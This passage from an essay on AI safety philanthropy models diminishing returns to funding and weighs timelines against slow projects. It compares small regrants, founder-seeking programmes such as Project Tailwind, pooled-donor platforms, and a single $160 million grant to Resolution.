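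Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made the most widely quoted forecast. According to The Next Web, she valued the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and assumed that they would give away 10% a year, or $37 billion. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would get another $1.85 billion a year and roughly double in size. If the donors gave half as fast and AI safety's share were 1%, the field would get $185 million a year. These sums would shrink if AI companies' share prices fell.

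### What the next dollar is worth

A common assumption is that returns to funding are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. If F is the field's yearly funding and k is a constant, the good done is k × ln(F), and an extra dollar adds k ÷ F. Suppose the field had $5 million in 2015 and has $1.5 billion in 2026, after removing double counting:

- in 2015, an extra dollar added k ÷ 5 million
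- in 2026, an extra dollar adds k ÷ 1.5 billion

An extra dollar does 1/300 as much good now as it did in 2015, when a donor could have doubled the field for $5 million. Doubling it today would cost $1.5 billion.

The fall is a reason to compare AI safety with other causes again. In the earlier example, $10 billion lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and $1 million prevented 8,000 deaths on average. Suppose instead that the field's total spending grows from $10 million to $10 billion and lowers the risk by the same amount along a logarithmic curve. The next $1 million after that prevents about 1,160 deaths on average. That is still nearly six times what the well-studied health programmes achieve, but the advantage is much smaller than before, and the one percentage point was a guess.

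The model leaves out several changes since 2015. Researchers can now test their ideas on powerful AI systems and use those systems to do some of the work. If a well-spent dollar buys ten times as much research as before, the value of an extra dollar has fallen 30-fold rather than 300-fold. The field's old budget was also too small for some useful projects, such as experiments that need a lot of computing power.

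Because the model divides the value of both safe and risky grants by 300, it also gives no reason to prefer safe ones, and the case against long shots needs a different argument.

### Better alternatives and less time

One argument is that the alternatives have improved. In 2015 a funder could choose among a handful of groups, few with much of a record. Today it can give more to organisations that have already done useful work. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what it received in the previous four years, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. To compete, a new project with a 10% chance of success now has to be at least ten times as valuable, if it works, as giving the same money to a group like Epoch or Redwood.

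Returns diminish within proven groups too, because the fortieth person an organisation hires may add less than the tenth. These groups raise the standard that a long shot must meet, but that standard should fall again as they grow.

Time is the other argument. Suppose a slow project needs eight years to pay off and a quick one needs two, and that each is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the projects' chances of finishing in time are:

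| Median time until transformative AI | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 95% | 83% |
| 4 years | 71% | 25% |

With a 30-year median, close to Open Philanthropy's view in 2020, the slow project has to be about 1.15 times as valuable as the quick one to be equally worth funding. With a four-year median, it has to be 2.8 times as valuable.

This counts against slow projects, but risky projects are not always slow. A campaign for a new law might have a 5% chance of success and be over within a year. AI may also speed up some work that used to be slow. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on the theory of alignment, which was once a good example of a bet that would take decades. Coefficient Giving has set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across longer timelines.

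### Problems that nobody works on

The logarithmic model gives a quite different result when a funder applies it to each problem separately. Suppose two problems are equally important, but one already gets $150 million a year and the other gets $1 million. Another $1 million adds k × ln(151 ÷ 150) to the first and k × ln(2) to the second, which is about 104 times as much. Even if there were only a 10% chance that anyone could make progress on the neglected problem, the expected value of funding it would still be about ten times as high.

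A well-funded field can therefore still contain excellent long shots. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. The gaps its grantmakers have named include a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology to verify that countries are keeping an agreement on AI. But a problem may also have no organisation working on it because informed people have looked at it and given up, which is why Karnofsky wanted funders to know a field well.

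Large funders can also overlook projects that are too small to be worth their time. Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, while Manifund's averaged about $26,000. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year handles about $130,000 per working day. If they divided their time in proportion to the money, they would have less than half an hour for a $7,200 grant.

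In October 2023, a Manifund regrantor made a grant of exactly that size to fund five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Manifund reports that he later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations officially commissioned by an AI company. Another regrantor gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then an idea for a game. It became a set of tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study neural networks.

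Although Manifund picked these cases for their success, they show that very small grants can still be useful in a field with hundreds of millions of dollars. Manifund argues for part-time regrantors on the grounds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible because most people know of one or two good projects that a foundation has missed, but few know of 50.

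### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving has responded to the gaps mainly by helping to create organisations. Its grantmakers pick a problem, decide what kind of group could address it, and look for someone to run that group. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a public call for founders of AI safety organisations, with talent scouts and a reward for referring a successful founder.

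The money comes in stages, as it does in venture capital. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

- $200,000 to $2 million, to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million, to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months
- $20 million to $200 million or more, to build a large one

Founders can apply for the next stage as soon as the work is going well, perhaps after three months. For the largest grants, Coefficient Giving expects "a meaningful likelihood of success". It seems to want to keep most of its long shots small and put large sums only into projects with better odds.

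Suppose a funder gives 20 teams $1 million each, then gives $10 million to the best four and $100 million to the best of those, for a total of $160 million. If only one team has a workable idea and the funder can recognise it at each stage, that team gets the $100 million. If early results don't help the funder identify that team, its chance of getting the $100 million is 5%. Project Tailwind warns founders that they will have "limited feedback loops", so the real chance is probably somewhere between 5% and 100%.

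Coefficient Giving has also made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is close to what Karnofsky recommended in 2016, when the grants were much smaller. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Moving quickly does little harm if the worst a project can do is fail, but a funder that investigates faster has less time to find out who has already turned a project down, and why.

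### Is there a shortage of grantmakers?

Hazell expected the world's 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers to be directing more than $1 billion a year before long, which would be $17 million to $33 million each. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. While recruiting in the spring of 2026, it estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and that hiring one fewer person usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. It extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

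Scott Alexander, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, did not see how this could be true. He named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund hires people for a month or two, some without long experience in AI safety, to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

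A team leader at Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can have room for more money for several reasons. It may want other funders to avoid depending on one. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff cannot reconsider every grantee every few months. It may be waiting in the queue. Or the extra spending may be useful but fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard. The team leader also expected most of the new staff's time to go into strategy and finding founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

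The reply is a convincing account of how both funders can be useful, since topping up a well-known group is fairly quick and starting a new one is slow. The reply is less convincing as a reason to leave money idle. Coefficient Giving itself argues that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time. If so, waiting a year for a renewal harms an organisation considerably, and a temporary recommender could handle some of the queue.

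Grantmakers may not be the scarcest people, though. Favaloro wrote that Open Philanthropy looked for technical projects it was missing and was somewhat surprised by how few were excellent and ready to fund. Manifund also sees a lack of good opportunities, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Hiring more grantmakers eases these shortages only if they bring in founders and researchers who would otherwise do less useful work.

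### Letting more people decide

Another way around the shortage is to give more people money to grant. In 2025, Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund hopes to raise $5 million for 2026, which could fund 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 newer ones with $50,000 each. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and Manifund is asking them to contribute some of their own money now that they can sell shares.

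Oliver Habryka opened Lightcone Commons to applicants in July 2026. He expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with another round every three months. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, describes several features that suit long shots. No funder can block another's grant, and some people can make quick grants on their own, much like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them.

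The platform also tries to keep new projects from going without money while several donors who like them wait for one another, a problem that gets worse as the number of donors grows. According to Lightcone Commons, donors, unlike investors, often want to give late, because if someone else pays for a project, they can spend their own money on something only they care about. On the platform, donors split the cost of a project in proportion to their budgets. If one of two donors with equal budgets would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 equally and the donor willing to give more pays the last $50,000.

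Removing vetoes makes the unilateralist's curse worse, although donors can read one another's objections before they commit. The 2% fee pays evaluators for their judgment but gives them little reason to look for small, odd projects. An evaluator earns $100,000 for directing $5 million to famous organisations and $500 for finding an unknown researcher who needs $25,000.

### One bet of $160 million

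Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, part of which grew out of Timaeus, is a very different kind of bet. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution was only a month old when it announced the money, which was about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a non-profit. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

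Resolution aims to develop alignment methods that give much greater confidence than today's, or to find out why that is hard. The second result would be useful to the field even if the project failed at its main aim. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, is an experienced researcher, but neither the funder nor the grantee has published an estimate of the odds of success.

Suppose the odds of success are 10%, so a single grant has a 90% chance of failing. If Coefficient Giving had instead made 16 independent grants of $10 million with the same odds, the chance of all of them failing would be only 19%. A risk-neutral funder should still prefer the single grant if its success would be worth more than 16 times one of the smaller successes. Resolution argues that it would be, because the work needs a critical mass of excellent researchers in close contact and a great deal of computing power. This is a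 reasonable claim, but a funder can test it only by funding a large research programme.

Resolution will also have a small budget to fund alignment research elsewhere. This may give outside researchers a funder who understands their work, but that funder's view of the subject will probably be close to that of the $160 million project.

### Does the money discourage ambition?

In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun complained that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious AI safety research, and thanked the people who had tried it without success. Braun accepted that such work could get funding, but thought that the people doing it often gave up far better pay and that funders struggle to judge proposals with no short-term milestones.

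An earlier essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, explains how this bias could arise without any funder intending it. Alice works on a hard problem, makes no progress, and either quits or loses her funding, while Bob works on an easy problem, produces something every year and stays funded. Suppose 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year funders renew the grants of 80% of the Bobs and 40% of the Alices. After three years, about 51 Bobs and six Alices remain, even though the funders treated both groups equally at the start.

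One of Braun's readers disagreed that funding was the problem and thought some ambitious work had harmed the field. The reader's example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. The reader thought it was probably bad for AI safety overall because the people working on it could have done more useful work instead. Some researchers in the area have also become less hopeful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports disappointment with the progress of ambitious mechanistic interpretability, including its own authors' work, and recommends more practical problems. That supports the claim that the approach underdelivered, but whether it was a poor bet depends on how promising it looked when people chose it.

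A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied to Braun that the organization had made at least $40 million in grants in the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in total. That sum is too small to include the grant to Resolution, which has similar aims. Together, these grants make it hard to argue that the largest funder avoids ambitious research. They are weaker evidence about whether it funds other kinds of ambitious work, or ambitious work by people its grantmakers don't know.

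The dispute is partly about whether losing money or researchers' time matters more. Money was scarce in 2015, but the main loss from a failed project is now its researchers' time. A funder with $1 billion a year cannot quickly replace ten good researchers who have spent three years on the wrong idea. It can limit the loss by paying a few people to test an ambitious approach before encouraging many more to join them. Resolution is hiring fast, so if its approach fails, its researchers' time may be a greater loss to the field than the $160 million.
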